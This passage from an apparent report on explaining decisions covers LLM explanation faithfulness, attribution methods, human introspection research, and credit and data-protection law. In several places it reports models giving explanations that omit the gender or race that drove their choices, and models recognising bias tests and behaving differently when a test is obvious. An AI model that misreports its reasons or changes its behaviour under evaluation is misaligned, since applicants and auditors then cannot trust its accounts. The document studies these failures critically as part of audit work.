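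*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from earlier research. Asked to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept the ages and personal qualities, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender.

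Changing a fact tests whether it was necessary for the decision. The firm can also test whether a fact was sufficient by keeping it and blanking out the others. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They had models match each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisers. They then ranked the three facts that a model had named as most important, once by necessity and once by sufficiency. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with average correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model. A firm that tells an applicant which factor mattered most should therefore say which test it used.

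The size of the change matters too. In a comparison using two models, Pawar and colleagues found that replacing the top-named fact with a very different value changed the choice of adviser about 62% of the time. Blanking it out did so about 53% of the time, and a similar value had less effect than a very different one. "Experience mattered" is therefore too vague, and an explanation needs specific values that someone can check, such as "six years of experience instead of two would have raised the score to 6."

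### Testing many facts together

The firm could also vary many facts at once and have the model score every combination. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) created 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 pairs three times, rating how likely the client was to hire the developer on a 10-point scale. A recruiter who spent one minute on each pair and worked 40 hours a week would need 72 weeks to go through them once.

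They then used regression to estimate how much each fact lowered the score compared with a strong candidate. The score fell by 2.25 points for too little experience, 1.2 for no track record on the freelance platform, and 0.7 for skills very different from those requested. It fell by only 0.06 for a bachelor's degree instead of a master's, and names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference on average. Adding up separate weights like these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so they are a good summary of how this model scored these profiles.

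The averages hid some small interactions. An Arabic name lowered the score of an otherwise ideal candidate by 0.026 points, but candidates with Arabic names lost 0.071 points less than others for having too little experience. Effects this small would rarely change an outcome, but larger ones could also cancel out in the averages and go unnoticed.

Testing every combination also produces some unlikely candidates, such as a developer with one year of experience who charges the highest rate. The model's reaction to such a profile may not show how it treats real people. Hoffmann and colleagues accept this because the facts have to vary independently for the regression to separate their effects.

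The hiring audit by Roy and colleagues varied the qualifications on résumés. They started with one résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, listing every qualification the job required. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, in every combination. This gave 15 versions for each job, or 210 résumés. Four models evaluated each résumé 20 times, giving 16,800 evaluations. The table shows the estimated change in the score, out of 100, when a software engineer's résumé lost one required qualification.

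| Qualification removed | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting programs through REST APIs | −1.7 | −5.5 | −3.8 | −10.7 |
| Automated testing | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Databases and SQL | −7.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −19.6 |

Removing the database experience led to a drop of almost 20 points with one model and less than 4 with two others. A firm that changes models therefore can't keep using its old explanations. Removing automated testing led to slight increases, which look absurd but may be due to chance, since the estimates come without margins of error.

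Scores again showed many changes that yes-or-no answers did not. When Roy and colleagues removed one required qualification, the average score fell for 79% to 100% of the jobs, depending on the model. The share of runs in which the model shortlisted the résumé fell for only 0% to 71% of the jobs.

One set of tests with names shows why comparing a single pair of résumés proves little. Surnames associated with historically disadvantaged castes and tribes made no statistically significant difference to scores overall. But GPT-OSS-120B scored one résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in that group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is not. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

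### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for a score among the facts in the résumé. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a blank résumé scores 1, a résumé with only a degree scores 3, one with only work experience scores 1, and one with both scores 4. The two facts together raise the score by 3 points. To divide these points, the firm adds the facts one at a time in each possible order and averages the increases from each fact.

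| Order | Credit for the degree | Credit for experience |
|---|---|---|
| Degree first | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Experience first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The credits add up to exactly 3, the number of points to be explained. Removing one fact at a time from the full résumé gives a total of 4 instead, because the score falls by 3 without the degree and by 1 without the experience.

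But the Shapley values don't show that experience only counts if the applicant has a degree. Imagine another model that scores a blank résumé 1, a degree alone 3.5, experience alone 1.5 and both together 4. Its Shapley values are also 2.5 and 0.5, but experience is now worth half a point with or without a degree. If an applicant without a degree asks whether experience would raise their score, the answer is no for the first model and yes for the second, even though the Shapley values are the same.

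Randomness causes another problem, because the same version can get a different score each time the model runs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) reports that the credits are no longer guaranteed to add up if the software reruns the model whenever it needs a score. Storing one score per version and reusing it solves this, but hides how much the scores vary. The firm could instead store the average of 20 runs for each version and report the variation separately.

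The number of versions doubles with each additional fact. Ten facts require 1,024 versions, or 20,480 runs if the firm scores each version 20 times. Twenty facts require more than a million versions. Naudot and colleagues describe a faster method that tries combinations of only a few neighbouring facts at a time and leaves the rest in place, but its credits may not add up to the total change in score. Many of the versions are also strange documents, including the blank résumé the calculation starts from, which the firm shouldn't let the model score in ordinary use.

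### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used method that avoids testing every combination. Like ContextCite, it deletes random parts of the text many times and fits a simple equation to the results, in this case the scores of the altered résumés. LIME gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original, because the equation only has to describe how the model behaves on résumés similar to this one.

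A common criticism is that LIME describes a substitute for the model and not the model itself. If a simple equation fits the four scores from the Shapley example as closely as possible, with each counting equally, the result is

score = 0.75 + 2.5 × degree + 0.5 × experience

where each fact is 1 if present and 0 if not. The equation predicts 1.25 for experience alone, but the model's score was 1. For both facts it predicts 3.75 instead of 4. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that if such a substitute were completely faithful, nobody would need the original model.

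This is a good reason not to treat the equation as an account of the model's inner workings. It's less of a problem for a rationale, because the firm can measure the equation's errors on altered résumés left out of the fitting. An error of 0.25 points hardly matters when the applicant scored 4 and needed 6. If the errors were 2 points, the firm shouldn't use the equation to explain the score.

### Several sufficient reasons

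Suppose the firm's model rejects an applicant who has too little experience and no certificate, and either problem alone would have been enough. If only the experience or only the certificate is added to the résumé, the model still rejects it, so neither problem seems to have been necessary for the decision. Adding both gets the applicant an interview.

The firm would have to test pairs of changes to discover this. Ten facts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the firm would have to score each combination repeatedly. Shapley values would split the credit equally between the experience and the certificate, which is fair but could suggest to the applicant that fixing one problem gets them halfway to an interview.

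A cut-off can have a similar effect even when each change raises the score. If the experience and the certificate are worth 1 point each, adding either one raises the applicant's score from 4 to 5, and the applicant is still rejected. The firm would notice that each one matters if it compared scores, but not if it compared only decisions.

### Correct reasons that make useless advice

Recourse is information that tells a person what to change to get a different decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that a correct reason for a decision may not provide recourse. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the US, but its assets are above the $100,000 limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A small LLM correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be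 rejected for owning the home.

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems and eligibility for US benefits, into programs that could calculate every reason for a rejection. Twenty LLMs then wrote explanations. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision without changing what the person had asked for. In six of the seven sets of rules, no explanation citing only one reason could pass for at least 95% of the rejections that had several reasons.

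Among 17,859 explanations of such rejections that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% failed. The leading commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time overall, but their average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the rejection raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

The test is lenient, because an explanation can pass by mentioning the right facts without saying how to change them. When Arunkumar V asked three smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, making those changes reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time.

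In these experiments, written rules made the decisions and the LLMs only explained them. A résumé scorer has no such rules, so a program can't calculate the reasons from them. But the firm can test its advice before sending it. If it plans to tell the applicant to get two more years of experience, it can add those years to the résumé and score the edited version 20 times. If the average is still below 6, the advice isn't enough, even if lack of experience did lower the original score. The firm needs this check even if the law requires it to give the main reasons for a decision.

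### Removing what the explanation left out

The method developed by Luo and colleagues changes the decision to fit the explanation. It has four steps:

1. A helper model lists the facts in the input.
2. The main model makes a decision and explains it, and the helper identifies which facts the explanation relied on.
3. The helper removes all the other facts from the input.
4. The main model decides again in a new conversation, using only what is left.

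Suppose the model gives the résumé a 4 and its explanation mentions only a lack of experience. The helper deletes the name of the university and has the model score the résumé again. If the score rises to 6, the university's name had probably been lowering it, even though the explanation didn't mention it.

Luo and colleagues measured the correlation between a fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations relied on it. On quiz questions selected because a planted hint had changed the answer, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. On questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, it rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen, and the margins of error were wide.

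The method can fail if the helper misreads the explanation or if facts are connected. For example, deleting the university's name does little if the résumé still mentions its alumni club. Qwen3.5-9B also relied on different facts in different runs, so the helper kept deleting different things, and new unexplained influences appeared. With résumés, an explanation that mentions only an applicant's weaknesses could also lead the helper to delete the applicant's strengths. Finally, the method does nothing about facts that the explanation mentions but that had no effect, so it leaves an unsound reason in place.

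### How the design of a test affects its result

A test that finds no effect may have been too insensitive to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, changing the names on otherwise identical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With extra data on hiring, they could rule out an average penalty of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. For lending and medical care, they couldn't have reliably detected penalties below 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively. A firm that tells a regulator it found no effect should also say how small an effect it could have found.

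Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran listed the same application under four names and allowed ties, the models tied them every time, as they did when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test for bias. These side-by-side comparisons therefore couldn't reveal a preference. The firm can avoid the problem by scoring each version in a separate request.

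To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker applications and balanced the names across them. In this version, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to the largest effect of race. In another test, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the difference between Black and white applicants, but the two groups had different applications. After Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for this, the wording had no detectable effect.

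Other changes to the task do affect the results. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank candidates side by side instead of scoring them separately, skills and demographic characteristics had more influence. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, bias appeared once the prompts included realistic details about the employer, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. To explain its own decisions, the firm therefore has to test with the same model, prompt and scoring format it uses for real applicants.

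## How well can people explain their own decisions?

People can often report fairly accurately how much each factor influenced their choices, at least when the options are listed in a table. They are worse at noticing influences that don't seem like reasons, such as the order in which they saw the options, and they can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. This matters to a rejected job applicant because the usual alternative to an LLM's score is a recruiter's, and recruiters may not know why they gave the scores they did.

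### Stockings and a job applicant

The best-known argument that people lack this kind of self-knowledge is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to Wilson's *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002). People explained their choice by the knit, the sheerness or the elasticity. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked about it directly, everyone denied that it had mattered except one person who was taking three psychology courses.

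A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is much closer to the résumé example. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors. Four were details in the file: that she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. The researchers measured the true effects by comparing the average ratings of readers who had and hadn't received each piece of information.

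The readers' reports of what affected their intelligence ratings were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and true effects. The correlations for the other ratings were much lower, at −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such information would affect their ratings. Their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports on every rating, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence.

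Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people apply a theory about what would plausibly cause such a judgment, and they are right when the theory happens to fit. The readers were right that good grades made a person seem intelligent because that effect is common knowledge. On this view, a recruiter who explains a score is in much the same position as the LLM in Sarkar's argument, whose explanation comes from outside the process it describes.

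People also cited factors that had not affected them. Students watched a film while somebody ran a power saw in the corridor, and 55% of them reported that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise. Wilson admits in the book that he and Nisbett had also expected the noise to lower the ratings.

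These experiments can't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

### Criticism and Wilson's revision

*Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (Smith and Miller, 1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute, and had used unsuitable statistical tests. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own reasons.

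The original analysis could easily have missed this. Each correlation compared five average reports with five average effects. With so few pairs, a correlation has to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so a correlation of 0.14 is weak evidence either way. Averages can also hide accurate reports. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reported this correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero, and the results would not show that the reports were accurate. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers couldn't measure how the coffee had affected any particular reader.

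The comparison with outsiders also has a weakness. If the readers and the outsiders give the same answers, both groups may be guessing, or the readers may know their reasons and the outsiders may guess well. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that this comparison confounds the test. They also think that participants' ideas about what the researchers wanted to hear could explain the results.

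Smith and Miller suggested that researchers should ask when people have access to their reasons, rather than whether they do. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, partly repeated the experiment with the job applicant and added a group that had to memorise the material. They found that only people who were forming an impression of the applicant lacked access to their reasons. The firm's recruiters also read résumés to form an impression, so they may lack this access too.

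Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that position may not have directly caused the choices in the stocking experiment, because people may have compared the pairs from left to right. If the pairs are identical, a shopper who switches to the next pair whenever it feels at least as good as the one before will tend to end up on the right. If she then says that the last pair felt softer, she may be correctly reporting the impression that decided her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that researchers have confused introspection about a decision process with knowledge of what caused that process.

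This supports part of the shopper's explanation, but the explanation still leaves out that she would probably have chosen a different pair if the table had been laid out in reverse. Anyone judging the fairness of the choice would want to know that. Similarly, Roy and colleagues found that the order of two résumés influenced LLMs comparing them, and order might also influence a recruiter who reads files one after another.

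Wilson later narrowed the claim in *Strangers to Ourselves*, where he separates the conscious self from the "adaptive unconscious", the mental processing that happens outside awareness. People have to guess at causes in the adaptive unconscious. But when a conscious thought causes a response, they have privileged access to the cause, and Wilson writes that the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases". His example is a customer who orders a chicken sandwich after thinking that it would be healthier than a burger. She can report that thought accurately, though she may not know what caused it.

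Wilson and Dunn (2004) wrote in *Self-Knowledge* that much of the mind is closed to introspection. In one of Wilson's studies, students recorded their moods every day for five weeks, along with factors such as their sleep and the weather, and then judged how closely each factor was related to their mood. Other students, who had only general knowledge to go on, gave similar answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* quotes Wilson's view that private information "doesn't seem to give us much advantage over strangers".

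### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a more direct method to detect false explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter put the photographs face down and slid the chosen one to the participant, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. In some trials, the experimenter then asked the participant to explain the choice.

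Participants noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time. Even counting people who claimed afterwards that they had suspected something, about three quarters of the switches went unnoticed. Most people went on to explain why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned details that appeared only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings. These explanations can't have described the real reasons for the choice, because they were about the face the participant had rejected.

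The researchers also compared explanations of switched and unswitched photographs and found hardly any difference in how detailed, emotional or certain they were. The wording of an LLM's self-explanation likewise doesn't reveal whether it is faithful. The LLM that justified both answers about David Silva's throw-in behaved much like these participants.

Still, the experiment shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, which is different from showing that they usually do. The participants were judging strangers' faces, with nothing at stake, and had little reason to remember them. When nobody switched the photographs, their explanations may have been perfectly accurate. A recruiter would surely notice if somebody handed her the file of an applicant without a degree after she had chosen one with a doctorate. She might not notice with two similar files at the end of a long day.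 (Later experiments suggest that giving a reason for a switched choice can also change what people choose next.)

### Bail decisions in two courts

Most of this research used students, shoppers or paid volunteers, but *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) studied real bail decisions in two English courts. These decisions are made by benches of magistrates, most of whom are trained volunteers rather than professional judges. The law directs them to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's ties to the community, and whether the defendant has complied with bail conditions before.

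Dhami used hearing records to compare two models. One weighed and combined all the relevant information, as the law intends. The other was a short series of questions about what other people had already decided. For one court, the questions were, in order, whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, whether a previous bench had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had. As soon as one answer was yes, the bench would impose conditions or send the defendant to custody. If every answer was no, it would release the defendant without conditions.

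In both courts, the short series of questions predicted the decisions better than weighing all the factors did. Dhami describes the courts' reliance on the police and prosecution as passing the buck. That reliance might be defensible if the police and prosecution had weighed the evidence themselves, but their decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

A rule can predict the magistrates' decisions well without being the rule they used. Dhami also compared the decisions with the legal criteria, not with each magistrate's own account, so some magistrates may have known that they were following the prosecution. But a defendant who was told that the decision was based on community ties and the seriousness of the offence would often have received the wrong explanation. The hiring firm could have the same problem if a recruiter sees the LLM's score first, agrees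 with it, and then writes a rejection letter about the applicant's experience.

### A more favourable result

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that people do know their reasons. It reports five studies with 1,144 people, using a method that avoids several problems with the earlier research.

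Each participant in the main studies made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. After making their choices, participants in all three studies reported how much they had cared about each attribute. With 100 choices from each person, Morris and colleagues could estimate that person's revealed weights and compare them with the reported ones. Nisbett and Bellows couldn't do this because each of their readers saw only one file.

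They also allowed for different ways of choosing. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, but only about 40% of these participants did. The others took shortcuts, such as always choosing the home with the better kitchen.

| Choices | Average correlation between reported and revealed weights | Without people who used a single attribute | Observers' average |
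|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

The second column of figures leaves out people who relied on a single attribute, because they only had to name it to get a perfect correlation of 1, which is much easier than reporting nine different weights. They made up about half of the people choosing homes and about 15% of those choosing films. Without them, the averages fall a little but remain high. The averages also remain high without the attributes that participants said they had ignored, so the accuracy didn't come only from knowing what hadn't mattered.

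The observers were other people who saw all 100 of a participant's choices and had to work out the weights from them. Morris and colleagues paid the observers for accuracy, but not the participants. The observers still did clearly worse. This contradicts the claim that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider does, and suggests that the participants weren't just inferring their reasons from their past choices.

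People's accuracy in explaining their choices doesn't quite prove that they introspect. Someone might already know that they hate small homes and report that, without having noticed anything while choosing. Morris and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, though they should have known their tastes better. Observers who resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and race also did no better than other observers. Still, the researchers accept that they haven't ruled out this explanation.

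The results surprised decision researchers. Before seeing them, 147 researchers predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the choices between homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, with an average prediction of 0.32.

### Shortcuts, biases and individual differences

Morris and colleagues also tested whether people notice their own shortcuts. Participants said how well each of three shortcuts described their choices: using only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they used, and considering which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. Depending on the study, between 35% and 47% of participants were right about all three, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

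These studies didn't test whether people notice that they favour one sex or race, which is more embarrassing than using a shortcut. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated not to see their social biases, or may see them but not want to admit it. They propose testing for subtler influences by showing people visual cues known to alter choices and asking whether they can report the change. An employer could learn more about bias in hiring from such a test than from the high correlation for kitchens.

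Accuracy also varied between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. How people chose, how well the statistical model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions also mattered, but together these explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Personal characteristics, such as reasoning ability and how insightful people considered themselves, didn't reliably predict who would be accurate. The firm would therefore have to test its recruiters to find out whose explanations to trust, rather than ask them how well they understand their own decisions.

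These results conflict less than they seem to with McCoy's finding that recruiters gave grades about 45 points out of 100 when their ratings implied about 81. A correlation measures whether the pattern of the weights is right, not whether their sizes are. Suppose a recruiter's ratings imply weights of 81 for grades, 12 for experience and 7 for activities, and she reports 45, 30 and 25. The correlation is 0.98, although she has understated the importance of grades by almost half. The people choosing homes also got the sizes roughly right, with an average error of 0.12 or 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those choosing films were off by 0.21.

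The recruiter in this example would correctly say that grades counted most. But an applicant who believed the reported weights might spend a year gaining experience that would hardly raise their rating.

### People and language models compared

The study of LLMs by Plunkett and colleagues, which Morris co-authored, used a very similar design. The table shows the correlations between reported and revealed weights in the two studies.

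| Who made the choices | Correlation | After training to report weights |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes | 0.80 and 0.86 | not tried |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | not tried |
| GPT-4o, implanted preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, implanted preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, preferences it already had | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, preferences it already had | 0.40 | 0.70 |

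Without special training, the models did a little worse than people choosing films and much worse than people choosing homes. After training, they did better than the people choosing films and came close to those choosing homes. The best human result Plunkett and colleagues cite is 0.80, though people in Morris and colleagues' second study of homes reached 0.86.

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams calculated them differently. Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, so everybody who relied on one attribute and named it contributed a perfect score. Plunkett and colleagues put all 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters, into a single calculation. Morris and colleagues also ran a regression on everyone's weights together, which is closer to the LLM method. On a scale similar to a correlation, it gave 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52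 for films. By that measure, the untrained models did about as well as people choosing films, and the trained models about as well as people choosing homes.

The tasks also differed in ways that could favour either side. The researchers had implanted half of the models' preferences at random, so common sense could not help the models report those. People could rely partly on common sense, since nearly everyone dislikes traffic. But the models had to report only five weights for each kind of choice, while people had to report nine. The last two rows of the table avoid implanted preferences, but the models were still choosing for somebody else. For example, a model might decide which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, which depends on its idea of a character in a novel.

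Neither study involved hiring or lending decisions. One of the models' tasks was to choose between loans, which is different from deciding whether to grant one. Morris and colleagues also point out that real choices seldom come as a table of attributes, and that people may find it harder to notice an influence when nobody has labelled it. A résumé, for example, doesn't list the prestige of the applicant's university as a separate attribute. The same could be true of LLMs. In the more realistic hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, their written reasoning left out the effect of race and gender.

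Both studies also measured general tendencies, which may not explain a particular decision by a person or an LLM. A recruiter might know exactly how much weight she usually gives to experience but not realize that she gave one résumé a 4 because she was still annoyed by the previous file.

For a fairer comparison, the firm could have its recruiters and its LLM score the same 100 résumés, ask each how much every factor had counted, and check the answers against the scores.

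## What explanations does the law require of human and automated decisions?

Laws that require an explanation usually require the main reasons for a decision. None of the laws described here requires an account of a model's internal mechanisms or of what went on in a person's head. Many decisions, including most decisions not to interview someone, require no explanation by law. The EU and the UK have extra rules for automated decisions, so the applicant who scored 4 can often demand more there when the model made the decision than when a recruiter did.

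### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law has some of the most precise rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. This applies whether a loan officer, a scoring formula or an LLM made the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender's reasons for refusing a loan must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system refused the loan, the lender may name only factors that the system scored. It must include every principal factor, even one that seems odd, such as the CFPB's example of the age of the applicant's car. If a loan officer refused the loan, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's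 file that the officer actually reviewed. If the lender uses both a scoring system and a loan officer, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was borderline and the officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

In Debevoise's terms this is rationale explainability, with the added requirement that the rationale be faithful. A lender breaks the rule if it sends respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. The explanation can still contain very little detail. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But a score alone, such as "You scored 4 and needed 6", is not enough. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the part of Regulation B under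 which failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

The CFPB also describes two ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. Suppose a system awards points for payment history, low debts and length of residence, and an applicant needs 65 points in total.

| | Payment history | Low debts | Length of residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 12 | 20 | 9 | 41 |
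| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| Average of all applicants | 31 | 42 | 12 | 85 |

One method compares the applicant with people who barely passed and finds the biggest shortfall. Payment history then comes first, with a shortfall of 18 points against 5 for debts. The other method compares the applicant with all applicants, and debts come first, with a shortfall of 22 points against 19 for payment history. The CFPB accepts both methods, so two lenders could accurately give different main reasons for the same refusal.

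An LLM doesn't score factors separately, so a lender that used one would need a different method of finding the main reasons for a denial. The CFPB allows any method that produces substantially similar results. For example, the lender could replace one fact about the applicant at a time with a value typical of applicants who just passed, and see which replacement improved the result most. Asking the model for its reasons would be riskier, because its answer can leave out the main factor.

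### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB used to have guidance on this problem. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that lenders may rely on the checklist of reasons in the official sample form only if the reasons they pick are specific and were the principal reasons for the decision.

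The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal didn't remove the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The official commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for algorithms that are hard to explain. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would treat AI, but a court could easily reach the same conclusion without it.

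### Decisions made by people

A private employer in the US generally doesn't have to tell rejected applicants why it rejected them. There is a partial exception if the employer relied on a consumer report, such as a background check bought from another company. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act then requires a notice, for employment decisions as well as for credit. The notice includes the source of the report and how to dispute it, but doesn't have to include the employer's reasons.

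An applicant who sues for discrimination can find out more. If the applicant has enough initial evidence, US courts expect the employer to state a lawful reason, and the applicant can try to prove that it is a pretext. The recruiter may have to answer questions under oath. In these cases, courts do examine a person's actual reasons for a decision, because the employer's liability can depend on them.

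Public bodies have to give reasons much more often. *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), an essay by three academics on Verfassungsblog, says that a person refused a social benefit typically receives a standard text citing the rules, a statement that the application didn't meet them, and instructions for reapplying or appealing. Officials don't have to describe how their brains produced the decision, which thoughts mattered most or how they overcame their own biases. The essay argues that the legal function of reasons is to let people compare the decision with its legal basis and challenge it. It concedes that this argument assumes the explanations people get now are good enough, and that telling someone they "didn't meet the criteria" may not be.

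US courts even protect officials from questions about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court let the agents' lawyers question him about how he had reached his decision, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this, just as a judge may not be cross-examined about how he reached a judgment. Courts make exceptions, mainly when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

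Courts can still reject an official's stated reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court compared this claim with the documents, found the reason contrived and sent the decision back. The Court had earlier blocked the questioning of the Secretary of Commerce, so the judges relied on the record rather than on his testimony about his reasoning.

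The law usually requires a human decision-maker to give a justification that someone else can check against the rules and the file, which is different from a causal explanation. English magistrates, for example, must give reasons when they refuse bail, but the benches that Dhami studied seemed mostly to follow the police and prosecution. An appeal would test whether a bench's reasons were good, but would probably never reveal that they weren't the real ones.

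US credit law is stricter on paper because it requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered. In practice, this requirement is much easier to enforce when a scoring system made the decision, because an examiner can recalculate the score. When a loan officer decided, the examiner has only the file, any notes and the officer's word.

### The EU right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make one only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Smith (2025) notes in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that academics long debated whether the GDPR contains a right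 to an explanation before recent case law confirmed that it does.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good. The explanation was easy to understand, but it apparently didn't describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

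An expert advising the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that led to each value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to produce a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

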